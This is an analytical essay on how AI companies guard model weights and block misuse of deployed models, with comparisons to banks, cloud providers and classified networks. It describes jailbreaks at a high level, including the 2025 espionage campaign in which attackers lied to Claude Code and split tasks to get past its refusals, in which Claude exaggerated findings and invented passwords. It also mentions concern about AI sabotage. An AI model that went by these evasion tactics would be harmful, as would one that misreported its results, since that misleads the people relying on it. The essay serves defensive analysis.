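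In 2001, the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gave the example of cash machine fraud. If an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or refund the money. British banks could more easily insist that their systems were sound and leave the customer with the loss. British banks still suffered more fraud, because staff who could dismiss complaints had grown careless.

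Phone companies had a similar incentive before Salt Typhoon, since the hackers tracked customers and officials. Anne Neuberger, then a White House deputy national security adviser, said that voluntary security measures were inadequate against attacks by states and called for regulation. The Federal Communications Commission adopted a security ruling in January 2025 and rescinded it that November.

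Banks now bear more of their own losses than most companies do, and their regulators are stricter. Finance still had 1,300 confirmed breaches, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), and exploited flaws were the first step in 22% of breaches in the sector, compared with 38% in manufacturing. This is weak evidence that liability improves patching, because a lower share for one method may only mean that others were more common.

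Attackers also weigh costs against returns. David Manheim argues in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* that much of the world is "secure by apathy", or safe only because nobody has bothered to attack it. If a target is worth $500 to a criminal and an attack works 2% of the time, the attack earns $10 on average, so nobody will spend $50 of a skilled person's time on it. If the attack costs only $1, it becomes worth trying on everyone. Manheim expects cheap language models to reduce costs in this way, and sees little sign that the companies able to fix the weaknesses will have to do so.

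If he is right, a clean record is poor evidence of good security. A small firm with no known breaches may have excellent defences, or it may have had nothing anyone wanted to steal until now. The same doubt applies to AI companies, whose model weights have been worth stealing for only a few years.

### What has held

Some protections have lasted for decades against people with strong reasons to break them. The Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher that protects a large part of internet traffic, became a US standard in 2001, and no practical break became publicly known in its first two decades. It came out of an open competition in which rival experts tried to break each other's designs, and its full description is short enough for one person to study. Attackers generally get around it by stealing keys or reading the data before it is encrypted.

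Formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that code does what its specification requires, has also done well in tests. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, professional hackers who were given access to one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer system could not get from there to the flight controls, which ran on verified software. However, a proof covers only what somebody thought to specify, and the helicopter's designers had kept the critical part small.

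Nobody has ever set off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Coded locks, two-person rules and armed guards all help prevent it, and governments accept enormous inconvenience to keep these weapons secure. Even so, in 2007 a US Air Force crew flew six nuclear warheads across the country by mistake, and nobody noticed they were missing for about 36 hours.

These systems have few ways in and change slowly, and their owners accept costs that a business with customers and competitors would find hard to justify. RAND's design for an SL5 inference centre shares these features.

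A long record without a known breach is also more convincing for some systems than for others. An unauthorised nuclear explosion could hardly go unnoticed, but the theft of a secret can, because the original stays in place. During the Second World War, thousands of people at Bletchley Park in England read German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, and the public learned of it only in the 1970s. Yet John Cairncross, who worked there, was passing decrypted messages to the Soviet Union. The German high command, unaware that its messages were being read, trusted Enigma until the end of the war.

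## How AI companies guard model weights, beside other high-security organisations

An AI company could also lose a copy of its most valuable file, the model weights, without noticing. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Chris Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that securing advanced AI "does not require starting from scratch", and pointed to access controls, trial break-ins and continuous monitoring. He heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so he also represents the industry's view.

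Model weights are awkward to protect with these methods because an AI company earns money from them only while they are running on computers to answer customers' questions. A bank, by contrast, can leave gold in a vault for years.

### The defences and where they fail

Each copy of the weights must be protected, and a thief can target the least protected one, so companies try to keep fewer copies. Researchers make extra copies for experiments and tests, and Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' laptops. A company can delete these extra copies, but it has to keep the ones that serve customers and add more as sales grow, often in data centres owned by other firms.

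Cutting the number of people with access to the weights also reduces the risk of theft. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. With 1,000 such people, the company faces about a 10% chance of theft each year, and with 50 people about 0.5%. Most researchers need to run a model but don't need a copy of its weights, so Anthropic planned in October 2024 to give them tools that work without direct access to the weights (Anthropic, 2026). But those tools can have flaws, and an outside attacker can still target the accounts of the few people who keep access.

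Two-person approval prevents a dishonest employee, or a hacker using one employee's account, from accessing the weights alone. It works badly if the second person approves requests out of habit, which is likely when colleagues ask many times a week. It also doesn't restrict software that can read the weights without approval.

Encrypting stored weights makes a stolen disk or backup useless to anyone without the key. It does little against an intruder who controls the server running the model, because that server needs the key to load the weights. Confidential computing reduces this risk by also keeping the weights encrypted in memory and releasing the key only to a machine that can prove it is running approved software. Someone with physical access to the chips may still defeat it. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of its old security targets, the company considered studying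 in February 2026 whether confidential computing could cover a model's whole development. It started with two other projects instead.

Limits on outgoing data only delay the theft of the weights, so they help only if somebody is watching during the delay. The company also needs a fast route for sending new models to its data centres, and that route needs separate protection.

Hardened hardware moves some security decisions out of software that an attacker might control. A physical security key, for example, won't complete a login on a fake page, even if the page fools the employee. But the company has to trust the device's maker, and a flaw in a chip is much harder to fix than a flaw in software.

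Vetting is meant to keep thieves from getting hired and to detect changes in employees' circumstances. It misses people with clean records who later decide to steal, or who are bribed or threatened into it. A private employer also can't investigate a candidate's debts, travel and foreign contacts as thoroughly as a government can.

### What the companies disclose

Anthropic publishes more detail about how it guards model weights than the other four leading American developers. Its Risk Report of February 2026 lists ten controls. A second employee must approve access, and the network limits how fast data can leave. Only approved software runs on employees' devices, and only approved devices can log in to systems that hold weights. Staff with powerful cloud accounts must log in again every hour. The system rejects requests from unapproved networks, even if they use a valid stolen login.

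The company's October 2024 plan also included fake model weights as bait for intruders and sweeps of its offices for hidden listening devices. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report of the same name, notes that the report lists the same ten controls, with caveats on six of them blacked out. The public version doesn't show which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't tell how well most of the measures work.

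OpenAI ties its security to a model's capabilities. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, and during development for one with "Critical" capability. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists measures OpenAI had begun during Astra's development, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights.

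These headings are sensible, but OpenAI gave few details under them. Its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* devotes two pages to managing security risk. By August 18 the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The other three companies say less. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommend protection from about SL2 to about SL4, with the highest level for models that could largely automate AI research. Google addresses these recommendations to the whole industry and says its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them.

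Meta's framework of February 2025 restricts access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. Meta promises to protect them against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, which gives it wide discretion. It has also publicly released the weights of many of its models, so those weights no longer need protection from theft. xAI's framework of August 2025 describes security sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from obtaining its critical model information. If that is accurate, xAI was trying to defend against roughly the same class of attacker as Anthropic.

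### Anthropic's standard and its exception for insiders

Anthropic calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It first applied them to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). ASL-3 covers both misuse by customers and theft of weights. Anthropic aims to be "highly protected" against theft by most attackers, including criminal gangs, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies.

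Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as people who have continuing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition depends on access rather than skill, so it could include many ordinary researchers.

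The exception covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until May 14, 2025, when Anthropic widened it, eight days before releasing Opus 4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main safety policy, gives the reasons in its changelog. The biological and chemical weapons danger that ASL-3 addresses comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. Anthropic thought people were more likely to get such a model by finding a reliable way around the filters than by stealing the weights, and that the few employees capable of stealing them added little to the risk. For models that automate research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI system itself.

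Critics found the timing suspicious, since a company that can't meet a standard has a reason to relax it. They also argued that weak protection against insiders helps outsiders too, because a hacker who takes over an employee's account gains that employee's access. Several of Anthropic's ten controls, such as the approved devices and the hourly logins, are meant to make stolen accounts less useful, which partly answers the second criticism. Anthropic's argument about numbers is weaker, because one employee who steals the weights could pass them to anybody, and the threat would then extend beyond the few people able to steal them.

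In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It had previously committed itself to whatever protections would bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, regardless of what competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI systems that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

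| | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | Research projects on "unprecedented levels of security" | Security roughly in line with SL4, strong enough that even top states gain little |
| Insiders | Central logs of all critical development work, with AI looking for suspicious behaviour | Controls that bind everyone, up to and including the chief executive |
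| Status | Public goals that the company grades itself on | No commitment to follow alone |

Anthropic therefore thinks the industry should guard against the same insiders that Anthropic's own present standard leaves out. It promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but it expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether it is ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that hardly any meaningful commitments remain, since the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. That seems to describe the policy accurately, though the old commitments were also less firm than they looked, because Anthropic had the power to rewrite them and used it.

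In the security roadmap it updated on October 19, 2026, Anthropic aims to broadly harden its systems by July 1, 2027, by completing "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. Anthropic also says there that AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027". If both dates hold, the models most worth stealing would arrive some months before the improved security.

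### How good the defences are now

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. She thought the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4, while others were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from spring 2026, put the leading companies at broadly SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and ordinary insiders. It noted that Anthropic's ban on unapproved software is an SL4 measure. But Anthropic uses network controls to limit outgoing data, whereas SL4 calls for hardware controls.

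Both estimates are informal. Thiergart called hers her own assessment and said that nobody states this information publicly, and the essay gives no method for its estimate. Both are consistent with Anthropic's statement in August 2026 that no leading AI developer, including itself, could currently stop sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day attacks. A company has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness, although it is easier to admit when its competitors have it too.

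Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and better models may help attackers more than defenders. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as the company closes other routes to a model's abilities, by checking customers more strictly and making it harder to train a copy on the model's answers, so weight security has to improve just to keep the risk from rising.

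In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic still applied only ASL-3 protection when it had a more capable unreleased model, called Model 2. He thought the theft of that model would be extremely bad. If he is right, its weights needed better protection even before customers could use it.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic says it has tried to align its programme with common business standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Auditors using these standards check whether a company has suitable controls and follows them, not whether a team of ten skilled criminals could steal the weights in six months, which is closer to what SL3 is about.

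A company could answer that question more directly by hiring such a team and publishing whether it reached the weights, without saying how. Anthropic's 2024 plan included outside specialists who would simulate insider threats and attacks through suppliers, but outsiders can't learn the results of tests from a plan to run them. Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold. Otherwise the company can choose whether to get a review, unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. A review that the trust requests may stay private.

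### Thefts and leaks so far

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, committed the best-documented theft from an AI company. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded to a personal account more than 1,000 confidential files describing the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train and run large models. He was also working with two technology companies in China at the time, one of which he had founded. Google discovered the main uploads only around the end of 2023. Its office entry records had recorded him as present on days when he was in China.

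In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Google probably had better security than any other AI developer, but Ding still took the files through his account, which was allowed to read them. He took no model weights, so the case is better evidence of how well know-how is guarded than of how well weights are.

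Weights have leaked from other companies without a break-in. In 2023 Meta gave the first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody soon posted it online. In 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a version of a Mistral model. In both cases the developer had given the file to people outside the company, so security at its headquarters could not have prevented the leak.

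In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. The company told its staff that April but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and seemed to have no link to a foreign government. The *New York Times* made the breach public more than a year later. A short list of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that few have happened.

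Anthropic had several security lapses in the spring of 2026. In March, a misconfigured website system revealed the existence of an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool Claude Code. In April, an outside tip led the company to discover that contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a kind of password that lets software send requests to a model. The contractors could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks, with no filters blocking biological questions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

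Anthropic closed off this access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody reached the weights. The contractors could therefore use the model only until Anthropic cut them off, whereas someone who had stolen the weights could have kept using it. Still, outsiders had gained access to one of Anthropic's most capable models through a supplier's platform, and Anthropic found out only because someone else told it.

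### What the law requires

No US federal law sets a general standard for protecting model weights. A January 2025 export rule would have imposed security conditions on storing the most advanced weights abroad, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer, by insiders as well as outsiders. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. But the law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company that promises little can comply easily. The maximum fine per violation is only about 1% of the $78 million that RAND gives as the cost of training GPT-4.

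SB 53 also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days. A theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could steal a model's weights and the company would have no duty under this rule to tell the state. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition that would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights.

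New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours.

European law is somewhat stricter. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity. The act doesn't define "adequate", but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives some guidance. Companies that sign it must say which attackers their security is meant to stop, including outsiders without state backing and insiders. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, and the code expressly counts a model copying out its own weights as such a breach. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

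A serious breach of the AI Act's rules for these models can cost a company 3% of its worldwide turnover, a far larger penalty than California's. How well this protects model weights will depend on what security regulators accept as adequate and whether they have the staff to check it.

### A bank, a cloud provider and a classified network

Other organisations have used most of the same measures for longer and usually under closer supervision. The table gives typical American arrangements, though individual organisations vary.

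| | AI company | Large bank | Large cloud provider | Classified government network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Ordinary background checks, staff from many countries | Criminal record checks backed by law | Background checks, with clearances for staff on government systems | Government investigation, then continuing checks |
| Separation | Divided networks that still connect to the internet | Separate duties, two people for large payments | Barriers between customers, and between staff and customers' data | Physically separate networks in guarded rooms |
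| Outside checks | Voluntary audits and partly redacted reports | Regular government examinations | Independent audits that customers insist on | Government approval and inspection |
| Penalties | Modest fines, mostly for broken promises | Large fines and limits on business | Lost contracts, some fines | Loss of clearance, prison |
| Cost in speed | Low so far, by choice | Delays to payments and new products | Heavy investment at first, then little delay | Months to hire, slow changes to software |

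US law bars people with convictions for crimes of dishonesty from many bank jobs unless a regulator agrees. Regulators also advise banks to make staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off each year, because many frauds are discovered when the fraudster isn't there to cover them up. This leave might catch an employee who had to keep hiding a longer theft, though it wouldn't catch someone who copied a file once and left. It costs much less than a security clearance.

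Banks can also sometimes get stolen money back. In 2016 hackers used Bangladesh Bank's access to an international payment network to request transfers of nearly $1 billion. Other banks stopped most of the payments, and the thieves got away with $81 million. An AI company can't recall its weights once somebody has copied them. Banks can tolerate some theft, and much of their security consists of noticing and reversing it, so their methods would need to be considerably better at preventing theft to protect weights equally well.

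Nobody has the kind of power over how an American AI company stores its weights that regulators have over US banks. Government examiners visit banks regularly and can see confidential records. After a former cloud engineer stole data on about 100 million Capital One customers in 2019, the bank's regulator fined it $80 million. US banks must also report serious computer incidents to their regulators within 36 hours, even if nobody has been harmed.

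Cloud providers are the closest match, since they run huge networks of similar machines and often host the AI companies' models. They also show that strict separation doesn't always slow work down. Amazon says its staff have no way to log in to the servers that run customers' programs on its Nitro system or to read their memory, and the security firm NCC Group found no gap in the design that would undermine this claim. Such a system takes years to design, but engineers then use it every day at enormous scale. An AI company would find this harder to copy for research than for serving customers, because researchers often need to look inside the model.

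Cloud providers have a mixed security record. In 2023 a Chinese hacking group obtained a Microsoft signing key and used it to read the email of about 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department was the first to notice, using logs it had paid extra for. A government review board concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. The key was far smaller than a file of model weights and should have been easier to guard.

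Classified networks have the strictest rules. Getting a Top Secret clearance often takes more than six months, and holders may have to leave their phones outside and work only in approved rooms. Insiders still leak secrets, as Snowden did. Jack Teixeira, a young Air National Guard member with a Top Secret clearance, received a 15-year prison sentence for posting classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Supervisors had already caught him looking at intelligence he didn't need and told him to stop, but he kept his access.

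Anthropic already has models on such networks. Its February report describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work that runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need at least a Secret clearance. The most capable model there at the time was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while commercial customers had the stronger Opus 4.6. Anthropic also said it didn't monitor how people used Claude Gov. Isolation kept outsiders away from the model but also prevented Anthropic from watching for misuse, so the government had to do that itself.

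### What stricter security would cost

Companies have a serious argument against simply copying the way governments protect classified work. Many of their best researchers are not US citizens, and Thiergart thinks the usual clearance process is too slow for the industry. In her view, the extreme compartmentalisation common in government would also reduce productivity too much, and few leading engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. She made these points as a leader of the effort to reach SL5, so they are not just excuses for avoiding the work.

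In May 2026, Anthropic was also "skeptical" that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. It continued the project, and by October it had built prototype environments to measure how much strict isolation would reduce productivity, though it published no figure. It had not put comparable effort into physical security, but it said it would soon deploy systems for running models in isolated environments. Isolating finished models is easier than isolating research, as RAND also found, and research would have to be isolated too before the weights of new models had the same protection.

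Emergency measures disrupted OpenAI's schedule in August. When the company announced its tighter controls, it had stopped its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, and had not said when the run would resume, according to Abdullahi, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Planned controls should disrupt work less than ones a company adds in a hurry, so this case doesn't show how much good security normally disrupts work.

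Anthropic argues that if careful developers slow down alone, the least careful ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their influence. This reasoning also applies to security, but it gives every company the same excuse for delay, since each can sincerely say that it is waiting for the others.

Critics reply that a company whose weights are easy to steal doesn't really have a lead. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival, and strict security would slow its work by 10%, or about 1.2 months a year. If a theft would erase the whole lead, the security saves as much time as it uses once it cuts the yearly chance of theft by 20 percentage points, since 20% of six months is 1.2 months. If the rival lacks the chips and know-how to make full use of the weights, and a theft would erase only half the lead, the security must cut the chance by 40 points. Nobody outside the companies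 knows the real numbers. This calculation also leaves out the harm the stolen model might do to everyone else, which is the main reason to want the security.

Some critics accept that SL5 would cost too much today and, like the SL5 Task Force, ask that companies be able to switch to it later. They also want companies to say what level of security they would choose if they had no competitors. Anthropic has partly done this by recommending roughly SL4 for the industry, which makes the gap between its own security and what it thinks necessary much easier to see.

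*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes that companies start with the most dangerous models they use internally, such as versions without safety training. Companies would protect these against at least OC4, the class of ordinary state operations, before extending that protection to everything else. The essay also recommends asking staff which restrictions they could accept. Some of these internal models have few users and no customers who depend on them, so isolating them would disrupt much less work. The hard cases would be internal models that do most of a company's research, because they are the most valuable to steal and the most disruptive to isolate.

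## How misuse of deployed models is blocked

A customer can do serious harm with a model without obtaining its weights, so a company that sells access has to judge requests from millions of strangers. It runs several checks on these requests because each check uses different information.

### One request, several checks

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to write a working attack on the software that controls a city's water pumps. Before the customer types anything, the company may know their name, payment card, country and whether the account has caused trouble before, but not what they want. If an account looks risky, OpenAI switches the model to a stricter setting that refuses more borderline requests, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

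The model itself may then refuse, because its developer trained it to decline requests like this. Whether it refuses can depend on the whole conversation, including any explanation that makes an odd request reasonable. But the model can't check whether the explanation is true, and it usually has no record of what the customer asked elsewhere. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. A universal jailbreak works on many such requests without new effort for each, so it is much more useful to an attacker.

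Companies also run classifiers, separate programs that sort text into categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two tiers. A fast classifier checks whether each conversation relates to hacking or to biological or chemical weapons. If it does, a slower model trained for safety decisions compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks the answer if it is too dangerous. Because the second tier checks the answer, it can catch attack code even if the request sounded innocent. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the model's internal numbers as it writes. If their pattern suggests that a harmful answer is coming, the system holds back the text until another check has finished.

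OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers, so that a trick that works on one is less likely to work on the other.

An attacker can also split a project into pieces that each look like ordinary work. Reviewing a whole account can reveal what no single conversation shows, such as repeated attempts or a slow move towards something dangerous. OpenAI's software flags suspicious accounts for deeper review, which is automated but sometimes also involves a person. However, this review often happens after the model has answered. Reviewing accounts is also harder when people use the model through another company's app, since all the app's users may look like one account. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier to each user so that it can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

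OpenAI can then restrict or ban the account. A banned user may open another account or go to a competitor. Reporting the user to the authorities can have a more lasting effect, because they can combine the company's records with other evidence and pursue the person. They can also warn victims whom the company can't identify.

### The price of refusing

Dangerous conversations are rare, so most of the conversations that even an accurate filter flags are harmless. Suppose a million conversations include 100 dangerous ones, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 99 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If a slower second check clears 95% of the false alarms, the system still blocks about 500 harmless conversations. A company can reduce that number by making the filter less strict, but the filter then misses more dangerous conversations.

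OpenAI reports figures for Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, that show this trade-off. Some come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested both models with safeguards on. OpenAI's own figures are for the models without the classifiers.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests handled safely (OpenAI) | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless biology requests not wrongly refused (OpenAI) | 98.9% | 97.8% |
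| Biology requests refused that should be (SecureBio) | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Harmless biology requests allowed (SecureBio) | 99% | 95.3% |
| Hacking jailbreaks refused (OpenAI) | 59% | 91.5% |

Astra handles dangerous requests more safely on every measure, but in SecureBio's test it wrongly refused almost five times as many harmless ones. Some of those refused will be scientists and security staff doing useful work. OpenAI expected more friction at launch than it ultimately wants. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

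### How well the safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks companies' safeguards and tells the companies what it finds. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. But protection varied between models, and AISI had found weaknesses in every system it tested.

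In spring 2026, AISI's testers spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step agentic tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

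Companies have reported better results since then. SecurityWeek reported that outsiders invited by Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the safeguards on its Claude Fable 5 model without finding a universal jailbreak. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which safeguards had blocked each attempt.

In its own searches, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits (working attacks on software flaws), and it added protections against them. Its testers could see the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which real attackers normally can't. Still, jailbreaks may exist even when outside testers find none. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and it aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

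Expert hours may become a poor measure of the effort needed to find jailbreaks, because the search can be automated. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Defenders automate the search too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports using more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to find universal jailbreaks before attackers did.

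The number of attempts also matters. Astra refused 91.5% of the hacking jailbreaks in OpenAI's test. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and an attacker would also have to get past the classifiers. But it shows why companies combine refusals with account reviews.

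### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Beijing denied involvement, according to The Express Tribune.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at a pace no human could match. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

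The attackers got past Claude's trained refusals by lying. They claimed to work for genuine security firms and to be running defensive tests, and they gave Claude tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. This reflects the general weakness of judging requests one at a time, since these became suspicious mainly as a series.

Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the attackers had stolen passwords and data, and they appear to have handed lasting access to some networks to other teams. Banning the accounts stopped the attackers from using Claude but did not remove them from those networks. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

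Claude's mistakes slowed the attackers down. It often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results. Newer models are much better at hacking and may not make the same mistakes.

The case is good evidence that safeguards can fail against a capable group and still limit the damage, though it provides little evidence of how often they fail. Anthropic could see only the use of its own models, and it found this campaign because the attackers used an account-based service that kept records. Anthropic could not have detected the campaign if the same group had run a model on its own computers.

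### Keeping the strongest abilities for vetted users

Companies increasingly use restricted release, giving the most dangerous abilities only to people and organisations they have vetted. A security researcher may need to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. That request can look identical to a criminal's, so the company checks who is asking.

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. Individuals must prove their identity with a government document and pass other checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* says they may test only systems they own or have permission to test. OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the highest-risk requests.

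The public version of Astra has substantial hacking ability, but its safeguards keep most customers from using it. In OpenAI's tests of writing demonstration exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, the setting for vetted defenders. For authorised practice attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. On a broader test of arbitrary hacking requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue.

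Anthropic similarly offers a public model, Fable 5, and a restricted one, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed. Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers through a programme called Project Glasswing. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the later Mythos 5.2 through separate verification programmes, whose terms are in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

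Restricted release depends on vetting, which people can cheat or bypass. The North Korean workers who used stolen identities to get past employers might get past an AI company too. A physical key helps keep thieves from using an honest user's access, but it doesn't stop a user who is dishonest. The contractors who reached Mythos Preview through a supplier in spring 2026 never had to pass any vetting for it.

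Even if restriction eventually fails, it can give defenders a head start. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the purpose of Glasswing was to let organisations find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available. The benefit depends on how long the head start lasts and how quickly organisations install the fixes.

### Open-weight models a few months behind

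Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. Once they do, the developer can't apply any of these checks or withdraw the model, and users can often remove its trained refusals, as a thief could with stolen weights.

Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed models at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on the tasks, and a model released just under seven months before it on the simulated networks. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The models' safeguards hardly interfered with the tests.

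Price was not a barrier either. One long attempt on a simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the older closed models whose performance it matched.

The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks this defeats the whole approach in the long run. His *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that people will pass unguarded models around as they once passed around hacking tools, and that having AI companies report malicious users would gain "a few months at best". He also claims that smaller open models, especially in groups, are already as good as the leading ones. AISI's results contradict that claim for hacking, at least for the models it tested individually. An assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also contradicts it, finding GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was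 about six months older.

Schneier's figure of a few months is close to AISI's, though, and the two differ mainly over how much those months help defenders. AISI treats the gap as time to prepare. Judging by the patching times in Verizon's data, four to seven months is long enough for many repairs, but it doesn't help the many organisations that never finish installing the patches.

If the same gap applied to Astra, released in September 2026, an open-weight model would match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. AISI warns against this kind of forecast, because its results don't show whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that closed models have made since April 2026.

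Another response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open model from the start. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing selected data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models and did little damage to their other abilities. But someone who has the missing data might undo the protection with further training. Removing data could still help in biology, where a novice may not know what is missing or how to get it. It seems less promising for hacking, since a model that writes and repairs software well has already learned much of what an attacker needs.

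### Copying a model through its answers

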